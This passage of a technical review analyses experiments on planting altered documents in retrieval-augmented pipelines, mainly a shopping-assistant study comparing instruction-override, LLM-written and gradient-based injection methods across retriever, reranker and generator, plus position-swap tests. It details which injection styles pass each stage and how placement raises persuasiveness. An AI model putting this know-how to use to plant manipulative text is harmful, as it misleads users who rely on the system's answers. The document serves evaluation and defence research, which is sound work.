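Position experiments disagree partly because they use different queries, and often too few of them. *Lost in the Evidence?* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce earlier findings about document order with newer models. The choice of queries was a major source of variation, and small query sets could hide or exaggerate an order effect. To find how many queries were enough, the researchers repeatedly drew subsets of different sizes and looked for the size at which the trends stabilized.

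Experiments with few queries can mislead. Suppose a new order corrects 12 percent of a model's answers and makes 8 percent wrong, for a true gain of 4 percentage points. By a rough calculation, 95 percent of experiments with 50 queries would measure something between a loss of 8 points and a gain of 16, and nearly a third would measure no gain or a loss. With 1,000 queries, the range narrows to gains of about 1 to 7 points. Cuconasu and colleagues used 1,500 questions for their reordering test, which on the same assumptions leaves an uncertainty of about 2 points either way, so their result rules out large average effects but not small ones.

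*Lost in the Evidence?* also re-examines an industry study and traces its discrepancies to evaluation choices such as using too few queries and relying on language models as judges. When an imperfect retriever supplied the documents, the effects of order and prompt length depended strongly on retrieval quality and the model. A position effect measured with hand-picked documents may therefore not hold in a real pipeline.

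### Position inside a document

A passage has a position within its document, and the document has a position in the prompt. For example, an injected sentence could be at the end of a page that comes first in the prompt. Moving the page doesn't test the effect of moving the sentence within the page.

In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the order of the documents fixed and varied the position of an edited statement within a document. For questions with known answers, they edited one statement in a passage to support a particular wrong answer. The edited statement was near the beginning, middle or end of the text. They tested each of 15 systems only on questions it had answered correctly without documents, and counted how often it now gave the planted wrong answer, which they call the misleading rate. This rate measures the influence of the edit more directly than accuracy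 does because it excludes unrelated mistakes.

When the prompt told the systems to treat the documents as the main source of truth, the average misleading rates were:

| Question set | Beginning | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 31.4% | 30.3% | 37.0% |
| HotpotQA | 35.8% | 32.8% | 41.3% |
| SearchQA | 29.3% | 26.9% | 35.0% |

The effect of position varied between systems, which the averages don't show. On TriviaQA, GPT-5.6 gave the wrong answer about 20 percent of the time wherever the statement appeared, while the rate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro rose from 18.9 percent at the beginning to 28.2 percent at the end. Instructions mattered at least as much as position. Instructions that let the systems rely on their own knowledge when it conflicted with the documents lowered the misleading rate by 11 to 14 percentage points on average.

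Zhou and colleagues compared the same questions across positions in two models. Under the strict instruction, the rate was higher at the end than in the middle by 10.9 points for one model (95 percent confidence interval 4.5 to 17.7) and 9.6 points for the other (2.5 to 16.7). It was also higher at the end than at the beginning. The difference between the beginning and middle could be due to chance in both models, as could every difference under the more permissive instruction. The evidence supports an effect of the end position under one instruction, but Zhou and colleagues caution that it doesn't show an effect of document order.

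The retriever can also have a position bias, possibly in the opposite direction. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025), researchers put the same relevant sentence at the start or the end of a document, and dense retrievers tended to score the version with the sentence at the start higher. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) uses a larger but less controlled test. It groups 92,749 questions by where the answer starts in its passage and checks whether retrieval gets worse as the answer comes later. Each group contains different questions, so differences between the questions could explain part of any decline.

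*Positional Bias in Long-Document Ranking* reports that many ranking models did no better than chance when the relevant text came after the first 512 tokens. Moving a statement near the end of a page could therefore make it more persuasive to the generator but make the page less likely to reach the generator. A frozen-context test would detect only the gain in persuasiveness. If the pipeline cuts pages into chunks, the statement's position within its chunk may matter more than its position on the page.

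### What this means for a planted document

Cuconasu and colleagues found that position had small effects on average over many questions, but it could still matter for a particular planted document. Suppose the document reaches the generator for 20 of 1,000 queries, and moving it from the middle of the prompt to the end doubles the share of those answers that repeat its false claim, from 30 to 60 percent. Only six more answers are wrong, so accuracy over the 1,000 queries falls by 0.6 points, which a test of ordinary size would miss.

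Reordering the same passages can change a model's answer to a question. In one example from Cuconasu and colleagues, the question was when the United States last hosted the Olympics, and the passage with the right answer, 2002, stood second in the prompt. With a hard distractor about the Summer Games in fifth place, Qwen answered 1996. When the researchers moved the distractor to third place, Qwen answered 2002. *Towards Order Fairness* (2026) reports that two small models, given inputs in eight random orders, answered a large proportion of test items correctly in some orders and incorrectly in others.

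Some of these changes might have happened even with the order fixed. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026), an audit of 18 models that handle images and text, also repeated prompts without changing the order. On one set of medical images, the rate of changed answers for one model was 0.03 with the order fixed and 0.10 with it varied. For another model, the rates were 0.10 and 0.14, so most of its apparent sensitivity to order was ordinary variation.

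Accuracy may also be the wrong outcome to measure for a planted document. A question about which kettle to buy has no single correct answer, so a seller's listing can gain many recommendations without any change in accuracy. Pfrommer and colleagues ran an experiment closer to that case and found an effect of position in every model, but the models had to mention the products being ranked. To learn how much position matters for one document, a tester has to move that document, for example by swapping ranks 6 and 10, and count how often its claim or product appears in the answer. The tester also needs repeated runs with nothing moved, to see how often the answer changes anyway.

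## Following an altered document through retrieval, reranking and generation

The order tests with hand-built prompts kept the set of documents fixed, so the generator always received the altered document. In a running pipeline, an alteration can also change whether the document reaches the generator. Yin and colleagues measured this by counting how many altered listings passed each stage of their shopping assistant.

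### Frozen-context and end-to-end tests

A frozen-context test, which alters a document after retrieval, estimates the effect conditional on retrieval. Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, points out that an end-to-end test, which re-indexes the altered document, estimates the total effect. The two effects can have opposite signs. Suppose a rewrite raises the chance that the generator cites a page it has read from 30 to 50 percent, but lowers the chance that it reads the page from 60 to 30 percent. A frozen-context test would show a gain of 20 percentage points, while the citation rate for the whole pipeline would fall from 18 to 15 percent.

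A frozen context is the right choice for studying the generator alone. Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, assumed that the retriever had already returned their documents because they wanted to know how language models handle false health claims. They found that misleading documents did less damage when the prompt also contained helpful ones, a result that doesn't depend on how the documents got into the prompt.

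End-to-end tests of injected text go back at least to *Rag 'n Roll* (De Stefano, Schönherr and Pellegrino, 2024), which sent planted documents through complete pipelines and found that moving a document up the retriever's ranking didn't reliably change the answer. Most techniques succeeded about 40 percent of the time, or up to 60 percent when counting answers that also contained the correct information. Yin and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the same listings and recorded what happened at each stage.

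### The listings and the edits

The queries came from ESCI, the same Amazon data set as the listings. In ESCI, people have labelled how well each product matches a query, and Yin and colleagues kept only queries with at least 40 labelled products. They drew 200 queries for BM25 and 200 for a dense retriever, and 55 queries were in both samples. The reranker read ten listings and the generator read five, and both used Qwen3-8B.

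For each query, the researchers altered the listing that the reranker had originally ranked tenth, the lowest of the ten it read. In separate runs, they altered the listing ranked sixth, which was one place too low to be passed to the generator. Neither listing could have been recommended without an edit, so any recommendation of an altered listing was due to the edit.

The appendices describe the setup a little differently. One gives the reranker 40 candidates, and another selects listings by their rank in the retriever's list. If the second description is right, some listings may have reached the generator even without an edit, and the success rates overstate the gain. There were probably few such cases, since listings with the weakest edits reached the generator in only 3.5 to 8 percent of the frozen-context runs at rank 10.

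Yin and colleagues tested seven methods of writing the injected text, which fall into three families:

- **Instruction override** adds a fixed instruction to favour the listing. It needs no access to the target system.
- **LLM-driven methods** use a second language model to revise the added text in response to the target system's output. The three tested were CORE-review, which resembles a customer review, CORE-reason, which resembles a buying guide, and TAP.
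- **Gradient-based methods** use the target model's weights to choose a short string of tokens. The three tested were SRP, RAF and STS. The researchers gave these methods the weights of Qwen3-8B itself, the most favourable condition possible.

They recorded three indicators for every altered listing, each either 1 or 0:

| Indicator | Equals 1 when |
|---|---|
| Retrieval survival | The listing is among the ten that the retriever passes to the reranker |
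| Reranking exposure | The listing is among the five that the generator reads |
| Generation success | The product's title appears in the generator's answer |

A listing must survive retrieval to be exposed and must be exposed to succeed, so the percentages cannot rise from one stage to the next. The frozen-context test fixes retrieval survival at 1 for every listing.

### What the reranker added

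Yin and colleagues began with a frozen context and added stages one at a time. When the generator read all ten listings in the retriever's order, the altered listing was tenth. When the reranker sorted the ten first and passed on all of them, the average success rate across the seven methods rose by 16.5 points. The injected text also influenced the reranker, which moved the listing up before the generator saw it. The gain averaged 25.5 points for the instruction override and the LLM-driven methods, and 4.5 points for the gradient-based ones.

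Passing on only the top five then lowered the average by 4.6 points. The cut hardly affected the instruction override, because the reranker usually put listings containing it in the top five. TAP lost 17 points and ended up 5.8 points below its rate without a reranker. A reranker can therefore help or hinder an injected listing, depending on how far it moves the listing and where the cut-off falls.

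### What the retriever removed

After the researchers re-indexed the altered listings, an average of 79.9 percent of those at rank 10 and 88.5 percent of those at rank 6 survived retrieval. At rank 10, listings altered with the instruction override had the lowest survival rate, at 59.3 percent. Listings altered with gradient-based methods survived 71 to 77 percent of the time, and those altered with LLM-driven methods survived 88 to 95 percent of the time. Yin and colleagues think the fixed instruction diluted the product description, whereas the LLM-driven text kept material relevant to the query.

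These losses don't show that retrievers resist injected instructions in particular. The unaltered listings were all in the top ten by design, so their survival rate could only fall, and adding harmless text of the same length might also have pushed some of them out. Martinez recommends a placebo edit of similar length for this reason, but Yin and colleagues didn't include one.

Ordinary rewriting can cause similar losses. *SAGEO Arena* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested ten ways of rewriting a page's main text, such as using simpler language or adding statistics, in a pipeline built over 171,003 web pages. Each rewritten page was re-indexed and the original query was run again. With BM25, the share of target pages in the retriever's top 20 fell from 58 to 53 percent on average. With a dense retriever, it fell only from 68 to 66 percent, probably because BM25 scores pages by the words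 they share with the query, so synonyms lower its scores more than those of a retriever that compares meanings.

Yin and colleagues found little difference between their two retrievers, except that CORE-reason reached the generator about 20 percentage points more often with the dense one. They tested this on the 55 queries that the two samples shared, which is too few to rule out a moderate difference.

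### End-to-end success

The table shows results for listings at rank 10, averaged over the two retrievers. Each row covers 400 altered listings. The frozen-context test in the last column includes the reranker.

| Method | Survived retrieval | Reached the generator | Recommended | Recommended in the frozen-context test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction override | 59.3% | 20.5% | 14.8% | 43.5% |
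| CORE-review | 92.3% | 61.3% | 46.8% | 55.0% |
| CORE-reason | 94.8% | 67.5% | 53.5% | 49.5% |
| TAP | 88.3% | 43.0% | 40.3% | 56.8% |
| SRP | 76.8% | 4.8% | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| RAF | 76.8% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| STS | 71.3% | 2.3% | 0.8% | 1.3% |

The methods lost listings at different stages. TAP and CORE-review listings survived retrieval at similar rates, but the reranker kept far fewer of TAP's. The generator nearly always recommended the TAP listings that reached it. A tester who saw only the recommendation rates, 40.3 and 46.8 percent, would have thought the two methods behaved similarly.

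Yin and colleagues write that the gradient-based methods "collapse below 2%" end to end. This is slightly wrong for RAF, which succeeded for 2.5 percent of listings with BM25 and 1.5 percent with the dense retriever, an average of 2.0 percent. The word "collapse" is more misleading, because the three methods succeeded only 1 to 2 percent of the time from tenth place in the frozen-context test, where the generator reads the listings directly. Retrieval and reranking therefore can't explain the failure.

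CORE-reason was the only method that clearly did better end to end. Its success rate rose by 4 points at rank 10, which could be due to chance. The evidence is stronger at rank 6, where success with the dense retriever rose from 55.0 to 75.5 percent. Yin and colleagues attribute the gain to overlap between the added text and the shopper's query, which retrievers score highly. Survival was already 100 percent in the frozen-context test, so retrieval could help only by changing the order in which the reranker received the listings.

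The rank 6 results also qualify the paper's main claim, that frozen-context tests greatly overstate the threat. These are the average success rates over all seven methods:

| Original rank and retriever | Frozen context | End to end |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 10, BM25 | 28.5% | 21.4% |
| Rank 10, dense | 31.5% | 24.0% |
| Rank 6, BM25 | 34.3% | 32.0% |
| Rank 6, dense | 31.4% | 34.1% |

At rank 6, CORE-review and CORE-reason both gained, and only the instruction override lost much. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out in the average.

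The choice of frozen-context test also affects the comparison. Most of the earlier studies that Yin and colleagues criticise had no reranker. In their paper, that kind of test gives an average success rate of about 18 to 22 percent with the altered listing in tenth place, compared with 22.7 percent for the full pipeline, so the full pipeline was no harder for injected text on average. The older test overstated TAP's success rate and understated the rates for both CORE methods. Its results also depend on where the tester puts the altered listing. Martinez notes that CORE's developers always put theirs last in a fixed list of ten.

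### One row as a chain

The results for the instruction override with BM25 show how the three indicators fit together. Yin and colleagues altered 200 listings at rank 10. Of these, 101 survived retrieval (50.5 percent), 31 reached the generator (15.5 percent) and 24 were successes (12.0 percent). Dividing each count by the one before gives a conditional pass rate, the share of the listings reaching a stage that also get past it:

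| Stage | End to end | Pass rate | Frozen context | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 101 of 200 | 50.5% | 200 of 200 | 100% |
| Reranker | 31 of 101 | 30.7% | 130 of 200 | 65.0% |
| Generator | 24 of 31 | 77.4% | 82 of 130 | 63.1% |

The overall success rate is the product of the three end-to-end rates, 0.505 × 0.307 × 0.774 = 0.120. The reranker appears to have been the hardest stage to pass and the generator the easiest. If the reranker had passed every altered document that was retrieved and the generator's rate had stayed the same, success would have risen from 12 to about 39 percent.

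The same reranker, given the same edits, passed 65.0 percent of listings in one test and 30.7 percent in the other. One possible reason is that the retriever dropped the listings that the reranker would have passed.

In the frozen-context test, the reranker rejected 70 of the 200 listings. If it had judged each listing the same way in the end-to-end test, it would have rejected at most 70 of the 101 listings that the retriever kept, and passed at least 31. It passed exactly 31, so selection alone could explain the result only if the retriever had kept all 70 listings that the reranker would reject.

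With the dense retriever, selection alone can't explain the difference. The reranker rejected 53 listings in the frozen-context test, and 136 survived retrieval in the end-to-end test. If the reranker had made the same decisions in both tests, at least 83 would have passed. Only 51 did, so it must have changed its decision on at least 32 listings. The most likely reason is input position. The frozen-context test always put the altered listing in tenth place, while the end-to-end test put it wherever the retriever ranked it. In a separate position swap, the reranker chose altered listings more often from tenth place than from sixth.

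The generator's pass rate rose instead, from 63.1 to 77.4 percent, but the second figure is based on only 31 listings. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 60 to 89 percent, so the difference could be due to chance. The later stages of a chain often have this problem because few documents reach them.

### Why a pass rate doesn't describe a stage on its own

A stage's pass rate depends on which documents the earlier stages let through. Suppose a tester alters 100 listings, half of them good matches for their queries and half poor ones, and the reranker passes 80 percent of the good matches and 20 percent of the poor ones. If all 100 listings reach the reranker, it passes 50, a rate of 50 percent. Now suppose the retriever drops 40 of the poor matches. The reranker passes 40 of the 50 good matches and 2 of the 10 remaining poor ones, so its pass rate rises to 70 percent even though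 the reranker hasn't changed.

The same problem complicates the *SAGEO Arena* results. Every target page reached the generator before rewriting, and the generator cited 50 percent of them. After rewriting, an average of 84 percent reached the generator, and the overall citation rate fell to 47 percent. But the generator cited about 56 percent of the pages that still reached it (47 divided by 84). For AutoGEO, the strategy that lost the most pages, it cited about 67 percent of the pages that still reached it, even though the overall rate fell to 39 percent.

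The higher conditional rates could mean that rewriting made the pages more useful to the generator, or that weaker pages dropped out before reaching it. To separate the two explanations, a tester could take the queries for which the rewritten page still reached the generator and check how often the generator had cited the original versions of those pages. If that rate was already 56 percent, rewriting did not make the generator more likely to cite them.

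Conditional rates can shift even when nobody alters a document. In a test reported in *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), BM25 ranked each target page against 50 competing pages. When the retriever passed ten pages to the generator, 51.7 percent of the unmodified targets were included, and the generator cited 85.2 percent of those. When it passed five, only 33.5 percent were included, but the generator cited 90.0 percent of those. The stricter cut-off kept the best matches and left each target with fewer competitors in the prompt, and either change could have raised the citation rate. Widening a cut-off may therefore lower the generator's citation rate even if the generator stays the same.

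Pass rates are still useful for finding where documents drop out of a particular pipeline, but it isn't safe to apply them to another pipeline, for example by multiplying one system's retrieval survival rate by another's generator pass rate to predict how likely an injection is to succeed.

### How far the results extend

Yin and colleagues acknowledge that they used one model family, with the same model as reranker and generator, so text that influenced one stage may have been unusually likely to influence the other. They also note that this design makes it difficult to compare models, because each model produces its own ranking before the edits. A different reranker would put different products in sixth and tenth place, so the researchers would be altering different listings.

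The experiment also covers only product search, and the pipeline received only each product's title and bullet points. A real shop's pipeline can also use ratings, reviews and sales history, which a seller can't change by editing a description. Other steps, such as query rewriting, personalised results or a check on the final answer, could strengthen or weaken the effect of an edit.

The overall averages also don't describe a typical set of shopping queries, because the researchers balanced the sample so that exact matches, substitutes, complements and irrelevant products each made up a quarter of the listings at rank 10. In the original data, 44 percent of products are exact matches and only 5 percent are complements. The balanced sample does help in comparing kinds of product, and TAP was weaker with irrelevant ones.

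Every altered listing had also been in the top ten before the edit. Text planted from scratch is harder to get into the results. Chang, Bao and colleagues, in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, found that ordinary queries never retrieved malicious text in any of 11 document collections unless its writer had optimised it for retrieval. The average survival rate of 79.9 percent therefore applies to altered listings and is weak evidence about new pages.

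### Which indicators an outsider could observe

A shopper with black-box access could observe only one of the three indicators, generation success, by checking the answer for the product's title. Measuring retrieval survival requires the list that the retriever passed to the reranker, and measuring reranking exposure requires the list that the generator read. Partial access might reveal one of these lists, though it isn't always clear which. The shopper also couldn't identify listings originally ranked sixth or tenth, because the reranker's order isn't visible outside the pipeline.

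With black-box access, a tester would see only that the instruction override succeeded in 24 of 200 attempts, and not that 101 altered listings passed the retriever, 31 the reranker and 24 the generator. The success rate would also be 12 percent in a pipeline that lost almost no listings at retrieval, if its retriever passed 95 percent of the altered listings, its reranker 16 percent of those it received and its generator 79 percent of the rest. Collecting more answers of the same kind wouldn't tell the tester which of the two pipelines was running.

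## Swapping a document's position at the reranker and at the generator

Yin and colleagues propose testing each stage separately by moving an injected listing within the list that the stage reads and checking whether the outcome changes. They tried this on the reranker and the generator of their shopping assistant. The reranker ranked injected listings higher when they came late in its input, while the generator recommended them more often when they came earlier.

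### How the swap worked

The researchers compared each altered listing with itself in two positions, sixth and tenth. To move a listing from one position to the other, they swapped it with the unaltered listing there and left the other eight in place. Comparing the group of altered listings originally ranked sixth with the group ranked tenth would have mixed the effect of position with differences between the products, because a product ranked sixth usually suits the query better than one ranked tenth.

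The researchers then had the reranker sort each list of ten and recorded whether the injected listing finished in the top three. Separately, they sent all ten listings straight to the generator and recorded whether the product's title appeared in the answer. Both stages ran at temperature zero, which makes a model choose its most likely output each time. With seven methods, two retrievers, two groups and two stages, the swaps added 56 runs of 200 queries each.

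For CORE-review, an unpaired comparison would have made the reranker's bias look much too small and the generator's much too large. Without the swap, the reranker put 55.0 percent of the sixth-place listings and 61.5 percent of the tenth-place listings in its top three, a difference of 6.5 points. When the same listings moved from sixth to tenth, the rate rose by 18 to 19 points. At the generator, the fall was about 35 points in the unpaired comparison but only 10 to 14 points in the paired one.

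### The size of the effects

These are the percentages for each method, with 400 listings in each row. The changes come from unrounded figures.

| Method and original rank | Reranker's top three, from 6th | From 10th | Change | Recommended by generator, from 6th | From 10th | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction override, 6th | 49.2 | 83.8 | +34.5 | 27.2 | 21.5 | −5.8 |
| Instruction override, 10th | 31.2 | 66.2 | +35.0 | 13.0 | 11.0 | −2.0 |
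| CORE-review, 6th | 55.0 | 74.2 | +19.2 | 64.8 | 50.8 | −14.0 |
| CORE-review, 10th | 43.5 | 61.5 | +18.0 | 40.2 | 30.2 | −10.0 |
| CORE-reason, 6th | 54.8 | 71.5 | +16.8 | 62.0 | 50.2 | −11.8 |
| CORE-reason, 10th | 42.8 | 58.8 | +16.0 | 39.2 | 30.5 | −8.8 |
| TAP, 6th | 48.0 | 76.8 | +28.8 | 82.2 | 71.2 | −11.0 |
| TAP, 10th | 40.0 | 57.8 | +17.8 | 86.5 | 77.5 | −9.0 |
| SRP, 6th | 3.2 | 6.0 | +2.8 | 11.5 | 5.8 | −5.8 |
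| SRP, 10th | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 4.2 | 1.2 | −3.0 |
| RAF, 6th | 3.2 | 6.0 | +2.8 | 12.8 | 6.2 | −6.5 |
| RAF, 10th | 2.0 | 2.2 | +0.2 | 6.5 | 2.2 | −4.2 |
| STS, 6th | 2.5 | 4.2 | +1.8 | 13.5 | 6.5 | −7.0 |
| STS, 10th | 1.0 | 2.0 | +1.0 | 5.2 | 1.0 | −4.2 |

Yin and colleagues first write that the opposite preferences held across all the methods, and their appendix claims this for every row, but they then claim it only for the methods that aren't gradient-based. The generator's rate fell in all 14 rows, but the reranker's rose in only 13. The reranker's rate didn't change for SRP listings originally ranked tenth, and it rose by only one listing in 400 for the corresponding RAF listings. Averaging the two groups gives a rise for all seven methods, but the rise is tiny for the gradient-based ones.

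The researchers give no confidence intervals or significance tests for the swap. In a paired comparison, the uncertainty depends on how many listings changed in each direction, which they don't report either. For example, with the instruction override on listings originally ranked tenth, the generator recommended 52 of the 400 from sixth place and 44 from tenth. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference if all 44 were among the 52, but could easily explain it if the two sets had no listing in common.

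The rates limit how many listings can have changed, so each row can be tested under the least favourable assumption, treating the listings as independent. All eight reranker increases for the instruction override and the LLM-driven methods remain significant at the 5 percent threshold. So do 12 of the 14 generator decreases, all except the two for the instruction override. None of the six reranker results for gradient-based methods is significant. The evidence for opposite preferences is therefore solid for CORE-review, CORE-reason and TAP. Only the reranker's preference is well established for the instruction override, and only the generator's preference is well established for the gradient-based methods.

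Yin and colleagues also suggest that the size of a change shows how strongly a stage affects a given method. That is hard to judge from percentage points alone, since a rate of 3 percent can't fall by 10 points. When moved to tenth place, the gradient-based listings lost at least half of their recommendations, while TAP's listings lost only 10 to 13 percent.

The outcome measured at the reranker also differs from the one that matters in the full pipeline, where the top five listings go to the generator. In the corresponding frozen-context tests, listings altered with CORE-reason and originally ranked sixth reached the top five 70.8 percent of the time and the top three 54.8 percent of the time. Of those originally ranked tenth, 71.5 percent reached the top three, so at least that many reached the top five. The gain in exposure from starting tenth instead of sixth could therefore be as small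 as 1 point, compared with 16.8 points for the top three. For the instruction override, the same calculation gives a gain of at least 20 points.

### What a tester needs to run the swap

Yin and colleagues describe the swap as a low-cost diagnostic for deployed systems that works "without requiring any white-box access to the pipeline". It needs no model weights, and each swapped list takes only one more call to each stage. But the experiment required three things that an outside user doesn't have: control over the order of each stage's input, access to the reranker's ranking, and a way to send documents to the generator without going through the reranker.

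A shopper has none of these. Editing a listing might move it up or down the retriever's ranking, but it would also change the text that the later stages read. An engineer who works on the pipeline, or a developer who built a similar one from separate parts, could run the whole experiment. Some outsiders could run only the reranker half. *Ranked by Position* (Zhang, Cheng and Chen, 2026) considers a reranking service whose clients submit an ordered list of candidates and receive the ranking. A client could perform the reranker swap without knowing anything else about the model. The swap is therefore a black-box test of a single stage, but not of a pipeline that hides its stages from the tester.

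Reordering the reranker's input can change both whether the injected listing reaches the generator and where it appears in the generator's input. A tester who sees only the final answer sees these effects combined, and they can cancel out.

### What opposite preferences mean in the full pipeline

The generator test used lists of ten documents, whereas the generator reads only five in the full pipeline. The generator recommended a listing less often when it moved from sixth to tenth place, but that doesn't show whether the generator treats first and fifth place differently in a list of five. A shorter prompt may also weaken the position bias, and the generator has less choice when it recommends three of five products than when it recommends three of ten.

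The reranker's late bias and the generator's early bias can favor the same document, because the reranker changes the order before the generator reads it. Yin and colleagues call the biases "opposing preferences", which they would be if both stages read the documents in the same order. Suppose an injected listing is tenth in the reranker's input, and the late bias helps move it to first in the generator's input. If the generator's early bias also holds among five documents, the listing benefits from both biases.

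The reranker result applies more directly because the reranker does read ten documents in the full pipeline. It implies that a listing may lose some of the advantage it had in tenth place if an edit improves its retrieval rank. This loss is hard to predict from two tested positions because the retriever and the edit together determine the listing's position.

Testing only two positions also can't show how either bias varies across the list. Yin and colleagues relate the reranker's result to the lost-in-the-middle pattern and the generator's to a preference for early items that other researchers have found in language-model recommenders. But a document would do better at the reranker in tenth place than in sixth whether the reranker favoured both ends of the list or increasingly favoured later positions. A document would do better at the generator in sixth place than in tenth whether the generator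 most favoured the first item or those in the middle.

### Why one model might behave in two ways

Both stages used the same weights, so a difference between models can't explain the result. The task, the prompt and the outcome all differed.

The reranker had to order all ten listings by their numbers, whereas the generator had to choose three, write out their exact titles and justify each choice. Bito, Ren and He (2025), in *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations*, show that the task can change how much input order affects the same model's output. They asked Llama 3.3 70B to rank a list of films, then gave it the list in reverse and compared the two rankings. They also had it build the ranking by choosing one film at a time from those that remained. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. With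 30 films, agreement was 0.47 when the model ranked the whole list at once and 0.69 when it chose one at a time. With 30 books, the figures were 0.47 and 0.65. This makes an explanation based on the task plausible, though it doesn't show that a change of task can reverse a bias.

The layout of the prompts is another possible explanation. In Yin and colleagues' reranker prompt, the query appears before the listings, which are separate messages, and again after them, before the request for a ranking. In the generator's prompt, the query appears only before the listings. The tenth listing is therefore the closest to the query's second appearance in the reranker's prompt and the farthest from its only appearance in the generator's.

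That difference could matter because many language models track word order with an encoding called RoPE, which tends to reduce attention to text farther from the query (Qiao, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias*). If that effect were strong in Qwen3-8B, it would help the tenth listing at the reranker and hurt it at the generator. This is a conjecture, since Yin and colleagues didn't vary the prompts. The generator's prompt also introduces the listings as the top retrieved products, which might lead the model to treat their order as evidence of quality.

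The outcome measures might account for some of the difference. The researchers counted a recommendation only if the answer contained the product's title. If the generator shortened titles more often for later listings, measured success would fall even if it recommended those products just as often. The reranker outputs numbers, so its measure doesn't have this problem.

Moving the injected listing from sixth to tenth also moves an unaltered competitor from tenth to sixth. If the reranker favours tenth place, the competitor loses that advantage as the injected listing gains it. This probably explains little of the reranker's result. If the competitor's move affected only its own rank, it could change the injected listing's rank by at most one place, which would matter only for listings near the boundary between third and fourth. But a language model doesn't score each document independently,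 so moving one could also change how it ranks the rest.

### Position bias in other rerankers and recommenders

The best position varies across other experiments with language-model rerankers. Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, found a bias toward later positions, like the one in Yin and colleagues' reranker. They gave Llama-3.2-3B lists of 15, 25 or 50 films in 20 random orders per query, without training it for the task. Films in early positions reached the top five less often than films in later ones. The researchers computed each ranking directly from the model's probabilities, so random variation in the output can't explain the difference.

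Rerankers trained for the job can have the reverse bias. Qiao and colleagues placed a relevant passage at each of 20 positions and tested three existing rerankers fine-tuned on ranking examples. All three ranked less accurately when the relevant passage came late. *ResRank* (2026) reports a similar problem in another trained reranker. Reversing the order of the retrieved documents lowered its average score on a standard group of search tests by over 6 points. A reversal moves nearly every document, so it can't show which positions mattered.

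Qiao and colleagues suggest that the early bias comes from both the models' design and their training examples. In the training data they examined, passages near the start of the input were much more likely to be relevant, so a model could learn to favour the start. They trained a new reranker after rebalancing the positions of relevant passages, and gave more weight to rarer movements between input and output ranks. Its accuracy stayed nearly constant across all 20 positions, though it did slightly worse than its rivals when the relevant passage was among the first few. Software can also add to an early bias. When a reranker leaves passages out of its answer, the software commonly appends them in their original order. If Yin and colleagues' software did this, it would have favoured sixth place over tenth, so this can't explain the late bias they found.

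In *Ranked by Position*, Zhang and colleagues found a third pattern. They moved one film through all 25 positions in a list without changing the other 24 films. Their reranker was also based on Llama-3.2-3B, but fine-tuned. Films in which the user had no recorded interest ranked best when placed in the early middle of the list and worse when placed first or at the end. The best and worst positions differed by 3.09 places in average output rank. The difference was 0.06 in a second reranker with the same training data and scoring method but a design that ignores input order.

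Bito and colleagues found a late bias using nearly the same model and the same film data. Besides the fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues differed in scoring the text of each film rather than its marker in the list, and in measuring average rank rather than a place in the top five. Any of these differences could have changed the curve, so one can infer little about a reranker's bias from the name of its underlying model.

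Recommenders have more often favoured early items. *Beyond Utility* (2024) tested seven language models by having each choose among 20 items, one of which the user had gone on to use. It reports that accuracy generally fell as that item moved down the list. Mistral was the exception. Its accuracy changed little on three data sets, and it favoured later items on a fourth, which was about music. Different positions were tested with different groups of users, but conventional recommenders stayed fairly steady across the same groups, so differences between users probably don't explain the whole decline. Pfrommer and colleagues' four models also favoured products listed early. The bias in Yin and colleagues' generator therefore fits a common pattern, while their reranker's late bias is one of several late biases that researchers have found.

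### Runs that would separate the explanations

The most useful extra experiment would swap the tasks between the two prompts, so that the model ranks all ten listings using the generator's layout and recommends three using the reranker's. The task would be the likely cause of the late bias if the bias appeared whenever the model ranked, and the layout would be if it appeared whenever the query came after the listings. Adding the query to the end of the generator's prompt, or removing its repetition from the reranker's, would directly test the conjecture about distance.

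To keep the outcome the same, both tasks could ask only for the numbers of the three best listings. Any remaining difference would then not depend on how accurately the model copies titles.

Moving the injected listing through all ten positions would show how each stage's bias varies with position. Shuffling the other nine each time would prevent any one competitor from always moving in the opposite direction. Bito and colleagues' 2026 measure, which suits this design, is how often documents at each input position reach the top *k* of a list of *K*. If position doesn't matter and the orders are random, the average over all documents should be *k*/*K* at every position, or 30 percent for the top three of ten. A single injected listing may do better or worse than 30 percent because of its content, but its rate should be the same at every position.

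Some other measures would not show the direction of a position bias. *Improving LLM-powered Recommendations with Personalized Information* (2025) defines position bias as the average distance between an item's rank at each input position and its mean rank over all positions. The distance is the same whether the item rises or falls, so an early bias and a late bias of equal strength would get the same score. Averages can also hide changes in individual rankings. In Bito and colleagues' 2026 experiments, one correction method made top-five exposure more even across positions, but the rankings it produced from different orders of the same list were almost uncorrelated (Kendall's tau below 0.13). A tester should therefore report how many listings gained and how many lost from each move, as well as the average.

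To find out whether the bias is specific to injected text, a tester would also need to repeat the swap with the original version of each listing and compare the two changes. Suppose moving to tenth place raises the reranker's top-three rate by 35 points for the altered listing and by 10 for the original. Ordinary position bias could then account for 10 points, and the other 25 would depend on the altered text. A placebo edit of the same length would show whether those 25 points came from the injected content or just from the added length.

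The generator also needs a test on the lists it normally reads. A tester could take the five documents that the reranker passed on, move the injected one through all five positions, and compare the answers. Repeating all the tests with a second model, on the same fixed lists, would show whether the biases come from the stages or from Qwen3-8B.

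## Replaying recorded searches with one thing changed

Yin and colleagues could swap documents at each stage because they had built the pipeline themselves. Selvam and Ghosh swapped documents in the records of an agent's own searches on 113 everyday questions, then had the model write each answer again. This is a frozen-context test, but the agent wrote the queries and a search engine chose the documents.

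### Recording the searches and choosing the pairs

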